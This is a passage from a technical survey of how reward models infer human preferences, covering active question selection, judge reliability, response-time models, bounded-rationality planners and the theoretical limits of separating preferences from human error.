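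Zhou and Biyik gave each method 60 questions on 12 simulated control tasks, with answers generated by a Bradley-Terry formula. Of the three selection rules, only information gain did at least as well as random questions for all five ways of representing uncertainty. But policies trained on the reward models from the different active methods performed about equally well. None of the methods fitted crowdworkers' labels well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to the workers having different preferences.

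Asking fewer questions helps most when each one takes a long time to answer. Park and Collins (2026), in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, consider robots that assist a person's movement, such as exoskeletons. The person has to try each new setting before comparing it with the previous one, and Park and Collins assume this takes two minutes. Nobody knows in advance how a setting will affect a particular person's movement or effort, so the system has to learn this along with the person's preferences.

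Their method looks one step ahead. For each candidate setting, it simulates what might happen and which setting the person might prefer, then updates its estimates. It then calculates how much uncertainty would remain about other settings near the boundary between better and worse. With 30 simulated users, the method needed 413 questions on average to predict preferences with 10% error. Choosing questions by information gain took 563, and choosing them at random took 958. The method would save 18.2 hours compared with random selection, but its 413 questions would still take one person almost 14 hours. Much of that time goes on fine distinctions, since the method reached the same error after about 50 questions on a test that left out the closest pairs.

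Choosing questions by information gain did worse than choosing them at random when outcomes had the largest number of dimensions tested. Park and Collins suggest that the method tended to select questions about parts of the outcome space where plausible reward functions disagreed only because there was little data. Learning which function is right in those parts may not help with the comparisons that matter.

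*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) presents a method for asking about features that people neglect when demonstrating a task, and tests it on real people. A person teaching a robot to carry coffee might steer it carefully around a laptop but forget to keep it away from bystanders. Earlier work can detect these neglected features from the demonstrations. The new method keeps what the demonstrations show about the laptop, discards what they seem to show about bystanders, and assumes that irrelevant objects have almost no effect on the reward. It then chooses questions by information gain, so they focus on the neglected features. In simulation, the method produced 13.0% more reward than the standard approach after five questions and 11.3% more after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%.

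In the study with people, 12 participants each answered ten questions on two tasks under four conditions. Correcting the starting beliefs improved recovery of the reward, as did telling participants which feature to concentrate on. That instruction also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload. The researchers had assigned participants a goal for the robot and told the system which feature was neglected. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned goal efficiently when the neglected feature is correctly identified, but not how well the method discovers their own preferences.

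The instruction also has a drawback. If people attend only to the distance from bystanders, their answers don't show how much laptop safety they would give up for more distance. For this reason, in simulations with one neglected feature, the instruction's benefit peaked after a few questions and then declined. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another preferred to balance the features personally.

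All four methods count every question equally, though close comparisons usually take longer to answer. The number of questions saved may therefore overstate the time saved.

### Choosing whom to ask

Developers can also choose which judge to ask. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) find that a less reliable judge is often more informative. Their model assumes that judges share the same reward function but differ in the rationality parameter β, which sets how reliably they choose the higher-reward option.

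As with lopsided pairs, a perfectly reliable judge's answers show which option is better but not by how much. A judge who sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them when the options are close, so the frequency of mistakes indicates the size of the gap. For a true reward gap of g, one answer carries information β² p(1 − p) about the gap, where p = σ(βg). With a gap of 1, this is 0.20 for a judge with β = 1, 0.42 for β = 2, 0.28 for β = 4 and only 0.02 for β = 8. The most informative judge for this gap picks the better option about 92% of the time.

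Barnett and colleagues choose, for each question, the judge whose answer should bring the learner's beliefs closest to the true reward. They tested this in a simulated restaurant recommender with three features, random questions, and 21 judges whose reliability, β, ranged from 0 to 4. After 100 questions, choosing judges this way gave more accurate beliefs than always asking the most reliable judge or picking one at random. The method tended to start with reliable judges, who quickly establish which features are good or bad, then moved to less reliable ones to measure how much each feature matters.

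This result only weakly supports hiring careless reviewers. The learner knew every judge's β in advance, and the judges' mistakes were random and became rarer as the gap between the options grew. If hurried reviewers all miss the fault in patch A, their mistakes aren't random, and how often they choose A doesn't indicate how bad the fault is. The model also leaves out what each judge costs.

### What response times add

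A computer can record how long a judge takes to choose at almost no cost. The *drift-diffusion model*, which psychologists use to explain choices and their timing, connects this time to the strength of a preference. The judge first spends some time, called the *non-decision time*, reading or looking at the options. Evidence then starts at zero and drifts towards the better option at a speed equal to the reward difference r, while random noise pushes it either way. The judge picks A when the evidence reaches a boundary at +a, and B when it reaches −a. A large difference usually carries the evidence to the correct boundary quickly. When the options are nearly tied, the evidence wanders and the choice takes longer.

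Count a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1. The model implies

P(A) = σ(2ar)

mean choice = tanh(ar)

mean decision time = (a/r) tanh(ar), or a² when r = 0

With boundaries at plus and minus one half, P(A) = σ(r), which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model. More generally, 2a plays the role of β. A more cautious judge waits for more evidence and so answers more slowly and consistently. Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time cancels the tanh terms:

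mean choice / mean decision time = r/a

This ratio is linear in the reward difference, so a learner can estimate rewards from it by linear regression. It also still distinguishes stronger preferences from weaker ones when choices are nearly unanimous. When a stronger preference moves the split from 99–1 to 99.9–0.1, the answers hardly change, but the mean decision time falls by about a third.

The next table applies the formulas with a = ½. The last column uses the variance of the ratio estimate. It assumes that people follow the model exactly and that the learner knows a and the non-decision time.

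| Split | Mean decision time compared with a tie | Answers for a standard error of 0.2, choices only | The same, with choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 100% | 100 | 100 |
| 70–30 | 94% | 119 | 106 |
| 90–10 | 73% | 278 | 137 |
| 99–1 | 43% | 2,525 | 234 |

Response times therefore add no information at an exact tie and a great deal when preferences are strong. Near-ties take longer to decide, but a learner that knew which pairs were close would still do best to ask about them. The table shows that, using choices alone, a 90–10 pair gives 36% as much information as a tie and takes 73% as long to decide, so it gives about half as much information per minute.

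A real learner doesn't have this information in advance. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) describes a system that has a fixed amount of a person's time to find that person's favourite option. It asks questions in phases, dropping the options with the lowest estimated reward after each one. The researchers fitted the drift-diffusion model to people's choices and response times in three existing datasets, then used the fitted models to simulate people. Adding response times consistently made the system less likely to settle on the wrong option. When the system used choices alone, concentrating on apparent near-ties did worse than spreading the questions out, because the system had to estimate which pairs were close and those pairs took longer to answer.

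Chatbot developers usually collect comparisons without selecting each question this way, and their reward models are neural networks. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, adapted the idea to that setting. Their method first roughly estimates the reward and the mean response time for each pair, then fits the reward again with a loss function designed so that small errors in those estimates have almost no effect on the result. For linear rewards, they prove that the error when learning from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while adding response times makes it grow only polynomially. Their method also beat training on choices alone in synthetic and partly synthetic tests, including one on preferences between images.

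These gains depend on the recorded time reflecting the difficulty of the choice. If a crowdworker stops to read a message, the pause can make their preference look weak. The 2024 study lists this as a limitation and suggests using eye-tracking to filter out such answers. Reading time is a bigger problem for long texts and code. Treating the non-decision time as unknown made little difference in the 2024 simulations, but these assumed that each person's non-decision time was the same for every question. Sawarni and colleagues note that this assumption is common for images, but that with language the time can depend on the text. If a reviewer needs nine minutes to read a long patch and one minute to read a short one, a learner that assumes a constant reading time will treat the extra eight minutes as evidence of a weak preference.

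Response times can also make a hasty judgment look more trustworthy than it is. The drift-diffusion model assumes that evidence accumulates at a constant average rate towards the option with the higher reward. In the patch example, the early evidence favours A because A looks tidy, and the evidence for B appears only after two hours of tracing. A reviewer who picks A after three minutes seems to prefer it strongly, so a learner that uses response times would score A, the faulty patch, even higher than a learner that uses only the choice.

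## How do models of bounded rationality infer preferences from imperfect choices?

A learner that treats a quick choice of patch A as a strong preference has the wrong model of how the reviewer chose. Researchers trying to correct this start with a *planner*, the process, including its limits and biases, that turns a person's reward function into behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour, always requires a planner, even if it is only the assumption that people choose perfectly.

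The usual method has three steps. The modeller gives each candidate reward function a prior probability, then simulates the planner to find how likely it was to produce the observed choice under each candidate. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(reward | choice) ∝ P(choice | reward, planner) × P(reward)

Suppose a person can take path X, which is worth 3 to them now, or path Y, which is worth 1 to them now and w later. The learner initially assigns equal probability to w = 0 and w = 5. The person takes X.

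| Assumed planner | Chance of taking X if w = 0 | Chance of taking X if w = 5 | Probability that w = 5 after seeing X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans fully | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Looks one step ahead | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Either of these, with even odds | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Plans fully, but chooses with β = 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 5% |

If the person plans fully, w must be 0, because otherwise they would have taken Y for a total of 6. Someone who looks only one step ahead compares 3 with 1 and takes X whatever the value of w, so their choice is no evidence about w. If the learner is unsure which kind of planner the person is, the choice also lowers its probability that the person plans fully from a half to a third.

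Watching the same person take X a thousand more times would leave the 33% unchanged, because every remaining explanation predicts X every time. The learner needs to see a different kind of choice, such as one where it already knows the later payoff.

### Boltzmann rationality as a price on attention

The last row of the table uses the simplest imperfect planner, the Boltzmann-rational one, which follows the choice formula that Jeon and colleagues use for all kinds of feedback. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, mention one statistical justification, which is that the formula is the most random way of choosing that still achieves a given average reward. That makes it a cautious default for the modeller but doesn't explain why people would choose that way.

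Rational inattention is one model of bounded rationality. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), the economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay consider a person who doesn't know what the options are worth. The person can get any information about them, but loses λ units of value for each unit of uncertainty that the information removes. The person maximises the expected value of the choice minus this loss.

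The cost term has a convenient form. The information a person uses equals the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between the choice probabilities in each situation and P₀, the person's average choice rates across all situations. The problem therefore looks just like training a policy with a penalty for moving away from its starting model, and it has the same kind of solution:

P(c) = P₀(c) exp(v(c)/λ) / the sum of P₀(c′) exp(v(c′)/λ) over all options c′

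where v(c) is the value of option c. If all the options look alike beforehand, P₀ cancels and the Boltzmann formula remains, with β = 1/λ. On this account β is high when attention is cheap.

P₀ matters when the options don't look alike. Suppose a reviewer knows that tidy patches are usually sound and picks the tidier one 70% of the time overall. Between two equally good patches, the reviewer will still pick the tidier one 70% of the time. A learner that uses the plain formula with β = 1 would explain this by giving tidiness a reward of log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, even though the reviewer may not value tidiness at all.

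The theory also penalizes the amount of information acquired but not the work of extracting it. Whether patch A has a fault is at most one bit, and the formula gives that bit the same penalty whether it takes two minutes or two hours to find. Jacob and colleagues make a similar complaint about Boltzmann models in general, in which the probability of an action depends on how good it is but not on how hard that was to discover. Planners that represent the thinking itself are meant to fix this.

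### Short horizons and temptation

The easiest limit to add is a short horizon. Planning algorithms typically compute the value of a situation by working backwards, adding the reward for the best action now to the value of the situation that follows. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, model a short-sighted planner by stopping this calculation after h rounds, so that rewards more than h steps away are ignored. The person in the example who looks one step ahead has h = 1. Changing other parts of the calculation produces other biases, such as optimism about chance events.

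People also make plans and then abandon them. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, model this with *hyperbolic discounting*, which multiplies the value of an outcome d days away by 1/(1 + kd). With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so a person would rather take $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today, while $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the same person plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when day 30 arrives.

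How such a person acts depends on whether they foresee this. In one of the paper's examples, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, which passes a donut shop, and ends up eating donuts. She is *naive*, because she plans as if her later self will share her present priorities. Beth has similar preferences but is *sophisticated*, so she predicts the temptation and takes a longer route to avoid the shop. A planner that always chose well, apart from random slips, would be very unlikely to take either route, because it would go straight to the café or, if it wanted donuts, to a nearer donut shop.

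Evans and colleagues jointly infer the person's preferences, beliefs, discount rate, noise level and type (naive, sophisticated or neither). In one example, a person eats donuts twice and reaches the café once, by the long route. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café visit as noise. Their model gives a 59% probability that the person prefers the café.

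The researchers drew these routes themselves, so they had no real person's preferences to check the answer against and compared the model with human intuition instead. Of 50 people shown the three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café, but the margin of error was 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. A separate experiment supports the model better. In it, 120 people rated explanations for Alice's and Beth's routes, knowing that both had usually gone to the café before, and they rated yielding to temptation and avoiding it highest.

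Without that background, people more often proposed simpler explanations, such as Alice not knowing that the nearer donut shop was open. The model also favoured these, because temptation explains the routes only if the café is better than the donuts by just the right amount.

### Planners that search

A short planning horizon works badly when the only reward comes at the end of a task, because a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead to find the reward has no basis for moving towards it. People who can't plan the whole way usually head for something promising and plan again when they get there. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, build a planner that does this. It draws a random search budget (the number of situations it may examine) and explores those that seem closest to the goal. It then carries out a partial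 plan to reach a promising place and searches again.

In one maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three gems, a person wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one door. The person uses the first key to get closer to the gem without collecting the other keys needed to reach it, and the plan fails irreversibly. The learner still infers that the person wanted the blue gem, because a planner with a small computational budget would make that mistake.

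The learner infers a person's goal by keeping a set of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. It gives more weight to guesses that predict the person's next move, and extends a plan only when the person reaches the end of it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared this with a standard method that computes a Boltzmann-rational policy for every goal in advance. In the maze with keys, the standard method took 55 minutes to start and still did no better than chance. Their method started in about three seconds and, three quarters of the way along each path, ranked the correct goal first 74% of the time.

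This is much better evidence about computation than about psychology. The standard method failed because its planning calculations hadn't converged. A version given the person's whole path in advance, which showed where to concentrate the calculations, reached 80%. Many of the test paths also came from the same search planner that the learner assumed.

There is less evidence from people, but it is encouraging. Eight pilot participants watched ten paths and guessed the goals. Their average guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the search-based method and 0.51 with those of the Boltzmann method that was given the whole paths in advance. When five people did the tasks themselves, the search-based method ranked their goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time in a word-building game.

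In all these tests, the learner chose from a list of three to twenty goals. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a related bounded planner but generates candidate goals from the observed actions. For example, when someone stacks a block marked "i" on one marked "n", the learner adds spelling "pink" to the candidates.

Jacob and colleagues treat each person's search budget as unknown and estimate it along with the reward. They tested this on simulated people with budgets of 1 to 20 steps of look-ahead, who walked through mazes with five exits. Their model predicted 44% of moves in new situations, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. It recovered the budgets almost perfectly, and they attribute the remaining errors to less accurate estimates of the rewards.

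They also used data from real people, but in tasks where the goal was already clear. One was a game in which a speaker describes a colour so that a partner can pick it out, and the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about how the other person will interpret the words. The other was online chess, where the budget is the number of positions searched and players are assumed to want to win. The inferred chess budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed. In the colour game, reasoning about the listener appeared only in the hardest rounds. These patterns make sense, but inferring budgets did little to improve prediction. The chess model predicted 44.2% of moves, against 43.8% for the best alternative, and in the colour game estimating budgets by difficulty did slightly worse than a Boltzmann model.

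### Limits that reveal preferences

Chan and colleagues found that a person's limits can make their preferences easier to infer. In a modified version of the example, X pays v now, where v is either 3 or 0.5, and Y pays 1 now and 5 later. A person who plans fully takes Y for a total of 6 whatever v is, so the choice reveals nothing about v. A person who looks only one step ahead takes X if v is 3 and Y if it is 0.5, so the choice reveals v.

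Their driving experiment has the same structure. A simulated driver with one of four reward functions has to merge into traffic, and identifying the reward function takes two bits of information. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whichever reward function they had, so their behaviour provided less than a hundredth of a bit. When drivers planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed went off the road to overtake, and the drivers' behaviour provided about one bit.

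Chan and colleagues also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in small random environments. At some strengths, seven of them revealed more about the reward than perfect planning did, but at many others they revealed less. Random error was one of the seven, because the frequency of mistakes shows how close the options are in value, as in the restaurant recommender.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that how a person weighs two kinds of mistake is easier to identify when the decisions are more uncertain. It considers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to merge a patch, where the reviewer could merge a faulty patch or reject a sound one. A reviewer who always knows whether a patch is faulty makes neither mistake, so the decisions don't reveal which mistake the reviewer considers worse. Decisions about patches with a 20% or 40% chance of a fault provide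 that information. The paper also proves that the trade-off can be identified even when the person doesn't decide optimally.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people in their experiments because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the learner's answer. The learner did better when it knew how the simulated person planned. When it wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality, it sometimes did worse than if it had learned nothing.

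### Fitting β to the person and the question

Most practical systems keep the Boltzmann formula, so a more modest improvement is to choose β carefully. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, argue that β should differ between types of feedback, since picking the better of two robot paths is easier than steering the robot. To calibrate β, they tell a person what to aim for, collect some feedback, and find the value that makes that feedback most likely. The learner then uses this value when the person's aim is unknown.

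Overestimating β does more damage than underestimating it. For example, a learner might be comparing two reward functions, a true one on which A is better than B by 1 and a false one on which B is better by 1. Each of the judge's answers multiplies the odds of the reward function it supports by e^β, which is 2.7 if the learner assumes β = 1 and 148 if it assumes β = 5. If the judge's real β is 1, there is an 18% chance that at least two of the first three answers are wrong. A learner that assumes β = 5 would then be at least 99% sure of the false reward function. A learner that assumes β = 1 would be 73% sure of it after two wrong answers and one right one.

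In simulated grid worlds, a fitted β also helped with some biases that the Boltzmann formula doesn't describe, including short-sightedness, but not with optimism. The most useful type of feedback also depended on β. Demonstrations revealed the most when the person was reliable, but comparisons revealed more when the person was unreliable, because a well-chosen pair leaves out the uninformative options.

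Ghosal and colleagues then tested seven people, who gave demonstrations through a deliberately slippery interface. Using a fitted β improved learning from these demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, because people answered those almost perfectly. It helped most when the learner could choose between the two types of feedback. Calibrating β requires people to adopt an assigned goal convincingly, which Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge will be difficult in some settings.

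Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, take this further and set β separately for every comparison. An AI system reads the prompt and the answers and estimates D, the probability that the person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. Then

β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to a half and k controls how sharply it falls. With the values used in the larger experiment, k = 30 and θ = 0.4, a choice with D = 0.3 gets β = 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets β = 0.05. The reward model trains on the usual loss with β multiplying the score difference, so a record with β near zero has almost no effect.

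Horter and colleagues used two sets of questions designed to trigger known biases. One has 205 questions covering eight biases, and the other has about 30,000 test cases covering 30 biases, one of which they excluded. A typical question describes a politically active woman and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is also a feminist. Many people choose the second answer, though it can't be more probable than the first. The researchers simulated the labels rather than collecting them from people, with three records favouring the biased answer for every one favouring the unbiased answer.

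On the larger dataset, a language model trained with β fixed at 1 gave the unbiased answer only 1.8% of the time, so training had again turned a majority into near-certainty. With β set for each comparison, it gave the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, up from 42.4% before training. On the smaller dataset, the figures were 49% with β set for each comparison and about 10% with β fixed. The 8-point improvement over the untrained model wasn't statistically significant, with only 21 test questions.

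Most of this improvement seems to come from the AI detector. The method beat fixed β by over 80 points on the 21 biases for which the detector distinguished the biased answer from the other more than 85% of the time, but by one point or less on the four for which it did little better than chance. A perfect detector would effectively delete the three biased records and leave the unbiased one, so it's unclear how much the simulated human labels contributed. Training directly on the detector's outputs would be a more informative comparison than the fixed and random values of β that were tested.

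Horter and colleagues also tuned the detector using knowledge that developers often won't have. They chose k and θ to separate biased from unbiased answers on questions where they already knew which answers were biased, although for the smaller dataset they set θ to the median bias score, which requires no labels. On the larger dataset, they also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types that the detector consistently got wrong, and reversed its scores for those. Developers can tune against the correct answers to probability puzzles, but a choice between two essays may have no correct answer.

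Lowering β also can't make a choice count as evidence against the chosen option, as a richer planner can. In the Boltzmann formula, it only weakens the evidence for that option. If the detector flags that a reviewer picked patch A because it looked tidy, β drops towards zero and the record has almost no effect on the learner's estimate, even if the reviewer would want B.

### A person who is still learning

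The planning models described so far assume that people know what they like but have trouble working out how to get it. Often, people are still finding out what they like. Someone new to a film service may try several genres before discovering a taste for thrillers, and an algorithm that counts every film equally will mistake those experiments for preferences.

Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, prove what an observer can infer from such a person's actions alone. They first assume only that the person has *no regret*, meaning that the average reward lost by not always taking the best action shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then find the best action by copying the person's last action, and loses little more reward than the person does. But the observer can't learn how good the other actions are. For example, someone who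 only watches thrillers would have no regret whether they enjoyed nothing else or liked every genre equally.

The result is more favourable if the person chooses by the Boltzmann formula, using estimates of their own enjoyment that become accurate over time. The observer counts how often the person has taken each action and solves the formula backwards:

estimated reward difference between a and b = (1/β) log(share of choices that were a / share that were b)

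For example, if 60% of the films were thrillers and 30% were comedies, the estimated difference is 0.69/β. Early experiments distort these shares, but less so as choices accumulate. If the person's total error grows with the square root of the number of choices, the observer's total error grows only slightly faster, so the observer's average error tends to zero.

The observer must know β, and the person must have tried every action at least once. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of every action's value, so the formula is inconsistent with bounded rationality. They leave the case of boundedly rational people who are still learning to future work.

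### What it costs to simulate a planner

Every method that simulates a planner has to repeat the simulation for each candidate reward function. With 1,000 candidates and ten possible planners, explaining one choice means solving 10,000 planning problems, although the person who made the choice solved only one, and probably solved it badly. The standard method in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' experiments took five hours to prepare for 20 possible goals in a computer-security task. In the patch example, finding out what a reviewer would have chosen after tracing everything requires actually tracing everything. The inference can therefore take more work than the considered judgment it was supposed to replace.

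The learner needs less computation if it assumes that people think only a little, because it has less thinking to simulate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method took about six minutes to prepare for the security task. Jacob and colleagues save computation by using *anytime algorithms*, which improve an answer step by step and can stop at any point. One run to depth 20 passes through depths 1, 2, 5 and 10, so testing all five budgets takes no more computation than testing the largest. The learner still needs a new run for each reward function.

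Inference also requires choosing which planners to consider, since almost any choice makes sense under some planner. Resource rationality, which assumes that people make the best use of limited thinking, gives a way to rank them. Suppose that in a person's usual situations, looking a second step ahead would change the decision one time in ten and gain 3 when it did. Looking ahead is then worth 0.3 on average, so the person should rarely do it if the effort outweighs that gain. If this raises the prior probability of the one-step planner from 50% to 90%, the probability that w = 5 after seeing X rises from 33% to 47%. If looking ahead takes little effort and the one-step planner gets a prior of only 10%, the probability that w = 5 falls to 9%.

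Zhi-Xuan and colleagues appeal to this principle to justify treating very long searches as unlikely. The chess and colour-game results give it some support, since people appeared to think further when they had more time or a harder problem. But it explains some mistakes better than others. A reviewer who skips a two-hour trace is plausibly saving effort. Alice's trouble at the donut shop has little to do with the effort of thinking, so a learner that considered only resource-rational planners would probably conclude that she wanted the donuts.

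## Can a person's preferences be separated from their limitations?

Paul Christiano, first author of the backflip paper, argues in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that more data alone can't fix a learner that considers the wrong planners. By this argument, the learner could watch Alice for much longer and still not work out that she likes the café and gives in to donuts. Christiano imagines a learner with unlimited computation and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The learner has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes practical limits on data and computation, and he considers it wide open.

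The table is enough for a system that only has to match the person, because a perfectly accurate model of someone can mimic them perfectly. To do better than the person, the system has to keep some of their behaviour and discard the rest, so somebody must specify which parts are mistakes. Predictive accuracy, which developers normally use to choose between models, can't identify those mistakes because the table already predicts everything the person does.

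In the patch example, the table would show that the reviewer picks A after ten minutes and B after two hours of tracing. It would also show what the reviewer picks when exhausted, or after an hour with a persuasive colleague who wrote A. Most people would trust the two-hour answer, but the table doesn't mark it as the best one.

With realistic amounts of data, a model that attributes the wrong goal to a person can even predict their behaviour better than one that includes the right goal. In an essay on the same difficulty, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the real goal could reach 100%, but minor errors in the model could bring its accuracy below 99%.

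Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that cognitive science will show that the question of what the human brain optimises isn't well defined. If there is a principled answer, he thinks it is most likely something like reproductive success, which isn't the answer anyone wants.

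### Any reward fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalize the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat a planner as a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A *planner-reward pair* (p, R) is compatible with a person's policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the learner already knows π and the environment perfectly, so it can learn nothing more by watching the person.

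"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" first proves that for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p, a function from rewards to policies, with p(R) = π. The proof is to let p return π whatever reward it receives. A reviewer who picks one code patch over another could therefore want tidy code, correct code or as many bugs as possible.

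Three of the compatible pairs are especially simple. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate, and the last column shows what each would mean for a system trained on the inferred reward.

| Planner | Reward function | What a system maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: does what the person does, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Copy the person, including the mistakes |
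| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Avoid whatever the person would do |

Any other pair of planner p and reward R can be reversed in the same way. If the planner −p is defined by −p(R) = p(−R), then −p(−R) = p(R), so someone who pursues R competently behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and consistently acts against that preference.

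Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully determine a reward function, but the gaps they knew about are less serious. Some are harmless. Doubling every reward, for instance, changes no preference. Observing an optimal agent in enough different environments can settle much of the rest. More environments don't help when the planner is unknown, because for any reward function, some planner fits whatever the person does in each of them. In the Bayesian calculation from the last section, the learner can't compute the probability of the behaviour under a given reward until somebody supplies a prior over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from facts about what is.

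A system that doesn't know the reward could still try to limit the damage. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 result by Everitt and colleagues to show how little this achieves. Let Reg(π, R) be the regret of the system's policy π, meaning the value of the best policy under R minus the value of π. Then for any π,

the largest Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ × the largest Reg(π′, R) over all π′ and R

Suppose the system must merge patch A or patch B, and rewards run from −1 to 1. The largest possible regret is 2, which occurs when the system merges a patch worth −1 and the other was worth 1. If the system merges A with probability q, its expected regret is 2q when B is the good patch and 2(1 − q) when A is. Tossing a coin makes both equal to 1, half the maximum, and any other q makes one of them larger. This worst-case analysis considers every conceivable reward function, however implausible, so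 a learner that could rule out most of them would do better.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data, and they choose among them partly by simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann test whether this works for planners and rewards. They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object.

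The argument builds one program out of another. It starts with the shortest program for any compatible pair (p, R) and adds an instruction to apply p to R, so that the program outputs the person's policy. A second instruction turns this policy into an indifferent planner and attaches a reward of zero. The program now produces a degenerate pair and is only slightly longer than the original. This holds even if the original pair is the simplest compatible one, so the degenerate pair's complexity is always close to the minimum. Similar steps produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs, and reversing a pair takes only two minus signs.

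They also conjecture that any pair people would find reasonable is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable pair has to contain the size of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers, such as digits from people's social security numbers, changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The pair would have to include that difference. It would also reflect judgments about what counts as rational, on which cultures and individuals differ.

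The negative result doesn't depend on the conjecture. Even if the reasonable pair were as simple as any other, it would still be roughly tied with its reversal and with the three degenerate pairs. If the conjecture is true, a preference for simplicity favours the degenerate pairs.

The result depends on the programming language. A language could use the single symbol 0 for the correct pair and require an enormously long program for every other pair, so that the simplest pair would be the correct one. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by definition. They call a language reasonable if the steps in their argument never add more than c to a program's length, where c is a number "that we feel is intuitively low enough". Ordinary languages seem to qualify, since finding the highest-reward action takes a short loop. Anyone building the correct pair into a language would also need to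 know that pair beforehand.

Even a small c can matter, though, because the usual way to turn lengths into probabilities halves the probability for each extra bit. If the minus signs took ten extra bits, the reversed pair would be about a thousand times less likely than the reasonable one. But this advantage depends on the choice of language, and a different language could give it to the reversed pair. And if the conjecture is right, the reasonable pair would still be less likely than the degenerate ones, because it would need far more extra bits than they do.

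Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann show that degenerate pairs are still close to the simplest when a program's running time is counted as well as its length. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs in the table, but one could still meet that requirement by using the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in others until the complexities balanced.

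### Where the missing assumptions could come from

People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include beliefs about what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The theorem only covers learners without such assumptions, so supplying them answers it, but they are difficult to write down. The variation between cultures that supports the conjecture also suggests that people share only a rough outline of these assumptions. That may be enough to reject the claim that a reviewer wants as many bugs as possible, but not to measure how much the reviewer cares about tidiness.

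Asking people about their own mistakes can narrow the range of explanations a great deal, but only if the learner assumes that people usually report their errors correctly. Without that assumption, the theorem still applies, because an answer is another piece of behaviour. Christiano's table already contains it, and for any reward, some planner explains it. Someone who did everything backwards, for example, would also give backwards answers. The assumption is plausible for a reviewer who finds the fault in A and says that the earlier vote was wrong. It is less plausible as a general rule. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people overlook their own biases and that even the order of questions changes how they assess their values.

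Resource rationality supplies the prior over planners that the Bayesian calculation lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that it could in theory redefine many biases as good uses of limited computation in the environments where humans evolved. But they think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The objection about goals is strongest if evolution did most of the optimising, and weaker where people learned a shortcut during their own lives, because they could have learned it while pursuing their own goals.

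The prior makes the anti-greedy planner very unlikely, since nobody who uses thought well would reliably pick the worst option. But it doesn't make the greedy pair unlikely. In that pair, people receive a reward for whatever they do, so they never make a mistake and hardly need to think. Excluding it requires an assumption about rewards as well as planners.

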